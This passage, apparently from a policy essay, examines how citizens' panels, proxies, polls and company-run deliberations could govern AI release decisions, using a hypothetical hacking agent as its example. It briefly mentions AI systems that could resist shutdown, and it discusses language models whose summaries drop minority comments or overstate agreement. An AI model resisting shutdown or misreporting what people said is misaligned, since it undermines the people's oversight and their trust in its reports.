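Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. If 100 people volunteer for ten seats, and 80 of them have degrees in a country where 40% of people do, the quotas reserve four seats for graduates and six for everyone else. Graduates then have a 5% chance of being chosen, on average, compared with 30% for non-graduates.

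When several quotas overlap, a poorly designed algorithm can make volunteers' chances of selection far more unequal than necessary. An older program called Legacy filled panels one person at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues found that it gave some volunteers almost no chance, especially those with several features that were common among the volunteers. For example, an older graduate from a region with many volunteers might never be picked.

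Their own algorithm, Leximin, works on whole panels. A volunteer's chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. If λ(P) is the probability of drawing panel P, and π(i) is the sum of λ(P) over every panel that includes volunteer i, Leximin sets the probabilities so that the smallest π(i) is as large as possible. It then does the same for the second smallest, and so on. In outline, the algorithm has four steps:

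1. It finds a few panels that meet every quota.
2. It works out the fairest lottery among those panels.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates, until no panel would help.
4. It draws one panel from the final lottery.

In one real case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. Under Legacy, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03%. Leximin raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted the result into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning panel's three digits live with lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance was 4.7%.

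Leximin is fair to volunteers, but not necessarily to all residents. Someone who throws the letter away, perhaps because she cares for a parent and can't leave home, has no chance of being chosen. Volunteers can also improve their chances by lying. In the example with ten seats, a graduate who hid his degree would raise his chance from 5% to almost 30%. Another rule, Minimax, keeps the highest chance any volunteer has as low as possible, which would reduce the reward for lying. But it often leaves many volunteers with no chance, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024).

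Leximin's final lottery also contains relatively few panels, so two volunteers might be chosen only together or never together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance of being drawn. The result is the same as picking names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes, but the paper's algorithm is much faster. The algorithm worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. On its own, this method gives volunteers less equal chances than Leximin but more equal ones than Legacy.

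For a body that rules on releases worth billions of dollars, the extra randomness may justify some inequality, because a company can't easily bribe or befriend members if nobody can predict who they will be. But once the members are known, the company can still try to influence the evidence they hear, so organisers should not let it choose the witnesses or write the question.

### What quotas repair

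Even if everyone accepted the invitation, a random draw could miss a small group. The chance that a group has no member on the panel is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the group's share of the population and n is the number of seats. On a panel of 100, a group that makes up 2% of the population has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of having no member. For a group that makes up 1%, the chance is about 37%.

| Group's share of the population | No member on a panel of 40 | No member on a panel of 100 | No member on a panel of 300 |
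|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 5% |

The column for 40 members is the most realistic. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) found that 40 was the median assembly size in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Self-selection makes small groups even more likely to be left out. If people in the 2% group are half as likely as others to volunteer, they make up about 1% of the volunteers, and their chance of having no member on a panel of 100 rises from 13% to 37%.

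A quota can guarantee the group a seat as long as at least one of its members volunteers. Organisers can also add members after the draw. In 2003 British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform drew one man and one woman from each electoral district, 158 people in all. The provincial cabinet then approved two more members, both Aboriginal, from the same random pool. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform called this a matter of credibility and good faith. Adding them was sensible, but if the organisers had set a quota before the draw, they would not have had to ask politicians to approve a change to the membership.

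Members can also leave. Before the British Columbia assembly began, five of the 158 withdrew and one died, and organisers drew substitutes from the same districts. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that some members often drop out around the first day, which can undo the balance the quotas achieved. A body can prepare for this by choosing reserves with similar features in advance.

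No panel can have a quota for every group. Quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee a fair number of young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. If organisers use six features with three values each, there are 729 combinations, far more than the seats on a typical panel.

A permanent body can give small groups seats in turn. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter and two others an eighth each. On a panel of four, the first group gets two seats, the second gets one, and the two small groups have to share the last. With a second panel, each small group can have the seat once. This would suit routine AI releases, since there will be many of them, but it would be less useful to a group that had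 no seat when the most dangerous model came up for decision.

Quotas balance only the features that organisers think to include. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, surveyed two groups in the UK, of 1,151 and 576 people. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary assembly members and chose which one would represent them better. Sharing a political party mattered more than sharing any demographic feature, such as age or ethnicity. For an assembly on climate change, sharing a level of concern about the climate also mattered more than demographics.

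The researchers then drew 250 panels of 40 from the larger group under each of several sets of quotas. With demographic quotas alone, the average panel would have had to swap almost four of its 40 members to match the group's level of climate concern. This was no better than a simple random draw, and adding a quota for party barely helped. A quota for climate concern reduced the number of swaps to about 1.4.

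So a panel on the hacking agent could have the right mix of ages and regions and still have too many people who already distrusted AI companies, or too many who loved their products. Organisers could ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and set quotas for the answers. But volunteers can misreport an attitude more easily than an age, and laboratories and campaigners would probably fight over the question's wording.

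### Why one member is not a mandate

Suppose dialysis patients make up 1% of a population and a quota gives them one seat in 100, because an attack on a hospital could interrupt their treatment. The seat goes to someone who knows what a missed session is like. But the other patients did not choose her, she has no easy way to ask what they want, and they cannot replace her.

A randomly chosen representative may also disagree with most of her group. If 60% of dialysis patients oppose the release, a randomly chosen patient will support it 40% of the time. With three randomly chosen patients, at least two will support it about 35% of the time.

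Whole panels have a milder version of this problem. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of a population supports a policy, support among 40 randomly chosen people will usually fall between 45% and 75%. Members may then change their minds as they learn more. That is the purpose of deliberation, but it makes the panel's conclusion a poorer guide to what everyone else thinks now. Spada and Peixoto recommend that organisers stop justifying assemblies as representative of the population, and suggest using them to include particular people whom existing institutions leave out.

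Sortition seems best used in AI release decisions to include people who would otherwise have no part in them, since a panel of 40 or 100 cannot credibly represent all of humanity. If designers want a group's representative to have a mandate, they need to let the group choose or recall that person. For example, a patients' association could nominate several people and have its members vote. Voters can also provide a mandate afterwards by approving a panel's recommendation. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and the public approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

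### Speaking for children and future people

Children can't vote in most elections, but many can tell a proxy what they think. In Wales, the Children's Commissioner supports a living group with recognised rights. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, ranks this kind of commissioner above one who only promotes a cause and below one who enforces legal standards. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is in the weakest category, promoter.

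A 2015 law created that post and required Welsh public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The Commissioner's strongest power is a formal review. The body under review has to take part, provide evidence and reply to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Only the first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, has used this power, and only twice. She told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action.

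It is hard to tell how much difference the office has made. In a written answer to the Welsh Parliament, *WQ98173* (2026), the Welsh Government credited the Commissioner with helping to bring about a 2023 duty on socially responsible public purchasing, but the government was defending its own law. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change. The Auditor General found that the law had influenced planning and everyday decisions but had not produced the system-wide change it was meant to.

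Money and law both limit the office. It has about £1.6 million a year to influence public bodies that spend almost £30 billion. Ministers control its budget, and new accounting rules prevent it from saving up for a review. According to the Caerphilly Observer, the Commissioner said he knew of no court challenge relying on the law that had obtained permission to proceed. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges and having parliament appoint and fund the office.

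A more powerful office also risks being shut down. Witnesses told the committee that Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation, and that the post was abolished after one term. They saw this as a warning against making such an office too powerful. One case can't show how much power is too much, but it shows that an office representing future people depends on politicians who answer to people alive today.

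Hungary's office lost its independence for a different reason. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) traces the office's origin to a proposal that a campaign group published in 2000. While parliament hesitated, campaigners set up an unofficial "shadow" ombudsman, who investigated environmental threats. Parliament approved an official one almost unanimously in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp by a two-thirds majority the next year.

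In 2012 a new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and made Fülöp a deputy. Fülöp's staff fell to four, according to a poster by the research project Converge. The deputy could still investigate independently, but could take a case to the Constitutional Court only through the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp resigned that year because of the changes, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the office itself (AJBH).

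Debisso and Szabó argue that the merged office has worked well. Szabó once held the post, so this is a friendly account, but their example shows what a deputy can still do. In 2013 the town of Ózd closed public water taps because some poor families had not paid their bills. The Commissioner and the deputy argued in a joint report that everyone has a right to a minimum amount of drinking water. The deputy probably gained some authority by acting with the Commissioner, but needed the Commissioner's agreement for the strongest step.

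Hungary's constitution explicitly protects the interests of future generations, but this did not keep the office separate. A proxy on an AI body would be at least as vulnerable, because the laboratory or government it obstructed might also fund the proxy. A budget fixed for several years and a rule that no single party can abolish the post would help. So would present-day allies, like the campaigners who kept the Hungarian proposal going for seven years.

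A proxy for AI systems would face a more basic difficulty, because nobody knows whether a system such as a hacking agent needs anything at all. A guardian for future people can at least assume that they will need clean water and working hospitals. For now, an AI system's proxy could present evidence about the system's welfare but would not need a vote.

### Experts and acceptable risk

Some people would give all the seats to experts. Members drawn by lot could not check whether the hacking agent can really combine three small flaws into an attack on a hospital, and they might believe whichever witness spoke best. A mistaken vote could then harm the people the body was set up to protect. Experts could also work faster, which matters to patients who would benefit from an early release.

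The usual reply is that estimating a risk and accepting it on other people's behalf are separate jobs. If each of 10,000 clinics has a one in 500 chance of a serious attack, a computer security expert can explain that about 20 clinics will probably suffer one. But whether 20 is too many depends on what the clinics would get in return and what their patients are willing to bear, which the expert can't determine from knowledge of computer security alone.

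The division is less clear in practice. Experts make judgements about values when they choose which harms to count, as OpenAI did when it chose its examples of severe harm. If one expert puts the odds at one in 500 and another at one in 5,000, the members have to decide whether to prepare for 20 attacks or two. Some knowledge of risk also comes from experience. A nurse at the clinic may know better than a programmer what happens when the records disappear for a week.

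These are reasons for experts and representatives to work together rather than for either group to decide alone. Spada and Peixoto describe a proposal by the political theorist Robert Dahl in which about 1,000 randomly chosen citizens would deliberate on an issue for perhaps a year, advised by a committee of scholars. Oregon has used a smaller version for ballot measures, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and advocates and then writes a statement for voters. For an AI release, panel members could decide before testing begins which harms the experts should examine, and ask them to include with each estimate the main reasons it might be wrong.

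A 12-member body for the hacking agent could combine several ways of choosing members. Associations of hospitals and clinics, including foreign ones, might nominate three members, and unions two. A larger panel drawn by lot could send five of its own members, who would report back to the panel, and the panel could replace them. Proxies for children and future people would take the last two seats. The experts would advise all 12 members but would not vote.

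## Asking the public, by poll and by deliberation

The 12 members of that body would still have to find out what people want from a decision about the hacking agent. Unlike a union, the public has no membership list, so the usual methods are polls, which record what a sample of people already think, and deliberations, in which a smaller group gets information and time to argue before giving its opinion. Both are now common in AI, and AI companies have sponsored several of the deliberations.

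### A majority against the pace

In September 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was moving too fast and 8% said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel recruited by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so the true share who thought AI was moving too fast is probably between 61% and 67%. In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view.

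Other pollsters got much the same result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, although 16% said they were not sure. Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) said the same.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults in late September. Someone who puts the risk at one in 1,000 might reasonably be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A body that heard only about runaway AI would therefore miss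 the more common worry.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% more excited. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly moved since, through three years of better models and wider use.

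In November 2026, Our World in Data published a comparison of five surveys, all of which found that more Americans felt negative than positive about AI. The United States is not typical of the world, though. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A laboratory that treated American opinion as the world's could overestimate or underestimate how positive people in other countries are about AI.

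Many people use AI often and dislike its impact, so wide use does not show approval. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) compared users with non-users in February and March. Among 546 heavy users, 34% had a negative view of AI's impact and 23% had a positive one. Light users and non-users were more negative.

### From slowing down to stopping

It is harder to tell what people want done about the pace. Several polls taken within about two weeks of one another in September 2026 found very different levels of support for a halt.

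The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and ban "superintelligent" systems that could resist being shut down. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds agreed with it. Politico asked 2,064 adults to choose between a pause and continued development (the poll's sample and dates appear in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults only whether slowing down would be good or bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

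| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Do you support a pause until a regulator sets rules, and a ban on superintelligence? | More than two-thirds support it |
| Politico | Should development of more advanced AI pause or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Which of four options on pace is closest to your view? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

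Support for a halt was more than two-thirds in a Data for Progress poll and 30% in a Quinnipiac poll. Public opinion probably did not change that much in the two weeks between them. Data for Progress asked about a single proposal that promised safety rules, which many people will agree to. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate choice, so people who might otherwise have supported a pause could choose that instead. The samples also differed, with likely voters in one poll and all adults in the other.

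Quinnipiac's two groups add up to 77% who wanted development to slow down or stop. So there is good evidence that Americans want AI to slow down, and much weaker evidence that most want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reached the same conclusion from its own September poll.

### Polls on who should decide

Polls that ask who should be in charge are the most useful for designing a body with seats, but their answers are less consistent. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. In that poll, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Eight in ten also wanted careful development, so some voters want AI developed carefully and still want the tech industry to oversee it.

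The ranking changes with the options people are given. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop it. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the first three places, followed by AI companies. But the companies came first among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI could already do, while people who knew more preferred scientists. Information may change people's minds, or the better informed may differ in other ways, such as being older and more educated.

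How much the public favors states over the federal government also depends on the question. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group that campaigns for stronger rules, reports that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. In the Fox poll, states led Congress by only two points, and most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. A voter could hold all these opinions, wanting federal standards but trusting the state more to enforce them.

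Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The poll of 1,502 registered voters was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Few people would choose the billionaires in a question worded that way. The answer also leaves open how the public should decide, which could be through a referendum, a citizens' assembly or an act of Congress. AI ranked last of 13 issues that these voters said they cared about, so a politician who ignored their views on it might not lose many votes.

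Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. This distrust gives some support for a new body, although people who distrust existing institutions may well distrust a new one too. The clearest agreement is on rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative it offered, though the institute campaigns for such standards.

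### Why a poll cannot grant consent

A poll can show that a claim of public consent is false. If a laboratory said that Americans were happy with the pace of AI, AP-NORC's 64% would refute it. But even if 64% called the pace about right next year, the laboratory could not treat this as consent to sell the hacking agent.

Respondents, like customers, cannot accept a risk on behalf of the clinic in Nairobi. They also answered a question about AI in general, which did not cover what the agent could do, who could buy it or whether the clinics would get repairs first. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from New Mexico, told the Associated Press that the speed of AI "doesn't really bother me". A pollster who recorded only that answer would miss that Opp also expected people to overuse AI and become lazy.

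Consent usually also comes with some control. A patient can agree to an operation on condition that a particular surgeon performs it, and can still change her mind on the morning of the surgery. A poll respondent can't attach conditions to her answer, and nothing happens if she takes it back. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take over, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

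Polls seldom make people choose between things they want. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted economic growth and less environmental harm. These goals can conflict, and the answers don't show which ones people would give up.

A poll is an imprecise way for the public to refuse AI deployments, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want the next model that designs medicines. In the introduction to *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier writes that polling gives "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge particular proposals. A citizens' assembly can put a particular proposal to people and let them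 question it.

### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have also tried deliberation, mostly to decide how their products should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what such a list should contain. They called the exercise Collective Constitutional AI.

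The Odyssean Institute, which promotes a deliberative process of its own, criticises the result. The participants were online crowd workers, chosen to represent the US population, and some of their principles were vague, such as that AI "should be more convenient" and that it "should be controlled and have limits". The institute blames the organisers for not explaining enough about how language models work. The institute is right that a developer can do little with "more convenient". But another suggestion, that a model should indicate when it doesn't have the answer, is a good instruction that developers still struggle to carry out.

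The public's list influenced only part of a model's training. But when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it credited the research with a new principle in Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights. One principle is a small change, but outsiders can trace how public input led to it.

### OpenAI's ten teams

OpenAI began its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme the same year and funded ten teams to test ways of asking the public about AI's behaviour. The teams' methods varied a lot, and *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes several.

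In one, *Democratic Policy Development*, participants read a guide, discussed an issue online, proposed policies and rated one another's statements. A language model then drafted policies from the statements that divided people least. Experts refined the drafts, and the public discussed and voted on the final versions. Another, *Democratic Fine-Tuning*, had each participant talk alone with a chatbot, which inferred a few of the person's values from the conversation. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, ran focus groups in which an AI moderator asked the questions and suggested policies for people to vote on.

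A fourth project, *Recursive Public*, let participants decide what to discuss. It built on vTaiwan, a scheme Tang had led for feeding public opinion into Taiwanese policy. People posted short statements about AI on a platform called Polis and voted on each other's statements. Software grouped similar arguments into a list of priorities, and participants then discussed one in depth and produced policy guidelines. This process is closer to what a body with seats would need, because the sponsor did not choose every topic.

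All ten teams could only advise. The Odyssean Institute objects that their work had no connection to OpenAI's release decisions, which continued to put growth first. In August 2025, OpenAI tried an exercise more closely tied to its products, asking more than 1,000 people from a range of countries to rank a chatbot's answers. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and revised some passages where people disagreed. As Anthropic did with its constitution, OpenAI decided which suggestions to accept.

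### Forums at Meta and beyond

Meta's Community Forums come closest to a conventional deliberation. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run them, and its associate director describes them in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025). Organisers recruit a representative sample in each country, give people briefing materials and put them in small groups, where they prepare questions for experts and policymakers. Over two years, two forums on AI chatbots and agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India. Participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed.

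A forum can be well run without having much effect on the company that paid for it. Siu does not name any rule or product that Meta changed in response to its forums. The article opens with news reports about Meta's internal guidelines for AI, as a reminder that a small group often decides such rules behind closed doors. Meta had consulted 1,500 people on chatbots, yet its own partner in the forums could still cite Meta's AI rules as an example of secrecy.

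In 2025 Stanford announced an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft. It would ask what users want from agents and help the companies develop common standards. A shared forum makes it harder for one sponsor to hide an awkward result, since the others have seen it too. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on Siu's list. The forum also focuses on users, which leaves out people such as the clinic's patients, who may never use an agent but could still be harmed by one.

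Through its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project repeatedly asks people in dozens of countries about their hopes and fears about AI. The answers could help a body track opinion outside the United States, but they are too general to guide a laboratory's decisions about a particular model.

### The charge of "market research"

Critics say the companies decide the most important question without asking the public. Obsolete, a newsletter on the race to build human-level AI, argued in November 2026 that the industry asks people how they would adjust its machines but never whether the machines should exist. It calls the result "little more than dressed up 'market research'" because the companies choose whether and how to use the answers. The Odyssean Institute uses the same phrase about OpenAI's programme, which it says assumed that AI was here to stay and that democracy should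 make use of it.

Obsolete directs its argument at Dario Amodei, who says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. It quotes him suggesting on a February podcast that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are slow. In September Amodei told CBS that democratic governments might jointly oversee the technology, which would be "the work of years". But he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, the public would get a say only after the most important decision had been made.

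Obsolete then asks whether any public, in a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit, would vote to let AI improve itself without limit, and it assumes that the answer is no. Given the polls, a no is plausible but far from certain, since many Americans prefer slowing down to stopping, and deliberation might change minds in either direction. The argument does not really depend on the answer, though, because companies that are confident of a yes lose little by asking.

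The term "market research" accurately describes who holds the power in these deliberations, but it describes the work itself less well. Companies do market research to find out what will sell, and usually keep the results private. The deliberations described here have mostly been public, and they asked people about their values as well as their preferences. People can also use published findings to challenge the sponsor. For example, if Meta's participants want people to be properly informed about chatbots, a journalist can ask Meta whether it informs them.

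The agenda-setting criticism is stronger. How Claude should answer a question about disability matters, but whether anyone with a credit card can buy a hacking agent matters much more to the clinic in Nairobi. None of the company exercises described here let the public decide whether to release a particular model. Ordinary people could handle such a question. Organisers could tell 200 people that about 20 of 10,000 clinics would probably suffer a serious attack, and let a clinic, a security firm and the laboratory each argue its case. The participants could then rank general sale, sale to vetted firms, a six-month delay for repairs, and no release. The laboratory would have to promise beforehand to publish the ranking and respond to it in writing before any launch.

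In a passage that the Odyssean Institute quotes, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that democratising AI through more of these exercises uses a lot of resources and is the wrong kind of response. Himmelreich would rather make existing government agencies and executives more democratic. That would suit a country with a capable regulator, and it would save people from deliberating about every new product. It would do less for people whose governments have no authority over any frontier laboratory.

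### What the organisers say

The organisers acknowledge the limits of this work. Siu writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to help make public input a regular part of technology governance. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026), who worked on governance at Meta and is now at IBM, similarly says that many early projects were "nice to have" and easy to keep separate from the decisions that mattered.

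Siu and Rose argue that the exercises are still worth doing. Siu, who has organised hundreds of deliberations, says they leave people better informed and better able to weigh competing goals. Participants also raise questions that a company's own staff would miss. Rose thinks companies now have a selfish reason to listen, because public hostility to AI has become a commercial risk. Rose would have the public set values and priorities, and experts work out how to put them into practice. Rose also suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could start by giving advice and later move to oversight.

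Rose's main evidence that listening to the public is worthwhile comes from Tang, who found that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Tang credits new digital tools and changes in the government's values and communication. But other things also changed in those years. Protesters occupied the parliament in 2014, voters elected a new government in 2016, and Taiwan kept COVID-19 deaths very low in 2020. Public participation may have contributed to the rise in trust, but we can't tell from these figures how much. An important difference from a company forum is that Taiwan's citizens could vote out a government that ignored them.

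The case for continuing voluntary trials is that someone has to learn how to brief a thousand people on AI agents before a legislature can sensibly require it. But a company may use its forum to argue against stronger requirements when legislators propose them. A designer can guard against this by asking the sponsor to sign a commitment before the first session, stating which decision the results will inform, who will reply and by when. A company that wants only favourable publicity will probably refuse.

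### When AI runs the discussion

Deliberation has always been hard to do with large numbers of people. A few hundred can talk in small groups, but language models can read long answers from 50,000 people and have the results ready for a meeting the following week, which no staff could do. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, expects them to make structured discussion possible for tens of thousands of people. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. California used similar tools to ask residents how to rebuild after the 2025 fires in Los Angeles.

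AI can also help people take part by translating, captioning meetings and explaining technical reports in plain language. A nurse in Nairobi could answer in Swahili at the end of a shift, without travelling to a meeting or needing to know what a software vulnerability is. For a decision that affects many countries, this may be the biggest gain, since travel and interpretation otherwise limit an international panel to a few hundred people at most.

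Lazar and Manuali distinguish four jobs that language models can do in a deliberation: summarising what people say, combining their opinions into statements that many will support, predicting what a person would think of a new option, and moderating the discussion. *Generative Social Choice* used GPT-4 to write new statements meant to represent participants better than their own had. In a test on abortion policy, 84% said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This shows that a model can put people's opinions into words, but not that they would accept a decision it made for them.

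Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that people with unequal power and deep disagreements need a fair procedure that everyone can see, and that some of democracy's value lies in people doing the work themselves. They are more hopeful about using models in the public discussion around those decisions, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. On this view, a model could help the clinic's staff understand the laboratory's safety report but should not cast the clinic's vote, even if it could predict that vote fairly well.

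Summaries can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice, even though they look like the safest use. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A model may put these under a general heading such as "community impact" or drop them. Even a proportional summary with 20 points would give them less than half a point. In a consultation on the hacking agent, comments from hospitals could be lost in the same way.

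Models also tend to make people sound more united than they are. In another of Weinberg's examples, participants disagree over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals, and the model summarizes this as broad support for "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Comments in a minority language may lose their point when the model sorts them under headings that suit the majority. If the body wanted to know whether people would accept a risk, a summary that hid the disagreement would be worse than none, because members might take it for consent.

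Some checks take little work. Staff could read 300 of the 10,000 comments, chosen at random. They would expect to find about six of the 200 from the neighbourhood, with about a 0.2% chance of finding none, and could then check whether the summary includes that concern. Weinberg also recommends showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them object. Tools that drop dissenting views more often than human readers do would not qualify for public use.

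Dependence on suppliers is harder to address. A few large AI laboratories and civic technology firms control most of the tools, and Weinberg finds no international standard for testing them. A supplier can change its model or its terms in the middle of a consultation, and few public bodies employ anyone who could tell what difference this made. When the consultation is about AI, the supplier may also have a stake in the result. If a laboratory's own model summarised what 50,000 people thought of the laboratory's next release, there would be reason to want a second opinion even if nobody suspected deliberate cheating. The public body could run the same comments through an open-source model on its own computers and have people read the passages where the two summaries disagreed.

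## Deciding how much power the seats carry

Suppose the 12-member body concludes that the laboratory should repair the clinics' servers before it sells the hacking agent. Whether the laboratory can sell the agent anyway depends on the body's powers. The weakest power it could have is a right to a written reply, and the strongest is a veto. In between, a body can act through government purchasing, shares and board seats, or licences. Americans proposed versions of all of these in 2026, and most of the proposals would give the power to officials.

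### Advice that needs a reply

Under the mildest arrangement, the body publishes its advice, and the laboratory must publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting that advice before release. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has a similar power over public bodies. The laboratory still makes the decision, but weak reasons can embarrass it, and a court or journalist can examine them later.

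Proposals for outside testing often don't require companies to act on the results. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required each frontier laboratory to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its precautions against catastrophe were adequate and recommend changes. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft included no way to make a company follow those recommendations, though an aide to Trahan promised that the final bill would.

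Deadlines can weaken advice further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. If five laboratories each submitted two models in one quarter and CAISI had enough staff to test only six, the other four could be released untested.

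Both schemes give the advisory role to technical assessors. A body of affected people could have the same right to a reply. That would be a reasonable power to start with while the body showed whether its judgement was good.

### A hundred citizens and the federal budget

A government can also give citizens power over AI by refusing to buy models that don't meet standards they choose. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen citizens from across the United States, serving two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. Federal agencies would then require in their purchasing contracts that models follow one of the three.

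The members would choose among constitutions submitted by laboratories, universities, nonprofits, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would test how models behaved under each one. The chosen constitutions would stand for two years, unless new capabilities made one inadequate and CAISI recalled the Council to amend it. No laboratory would have to comply, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts by refusing, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard.

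This is one of the few current proposals in which ordinary people would hold a power themselves. Its main limit is that the constitution governs only how a model behaves, so the Council would have no say in when a company releases the model or to whom. The Council could choose a constitution that forbids attacks on hospitals, but the laboratory could still sell private customers a hacking agent trained on a different one. The proposal's leverage also depends on how much the government buys. A laboratory that gets 5% of its revenue from federal contracts will not accept a rule that costs it 10% elsewhere.

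CAISI and industry experts would prepare the training, and laboratories would probably submit many of the candidate documents, so members could end up choosing only among documents that suit the companies. The petition route reduces this risk, and critics of the laboratories could also write part of the training material.

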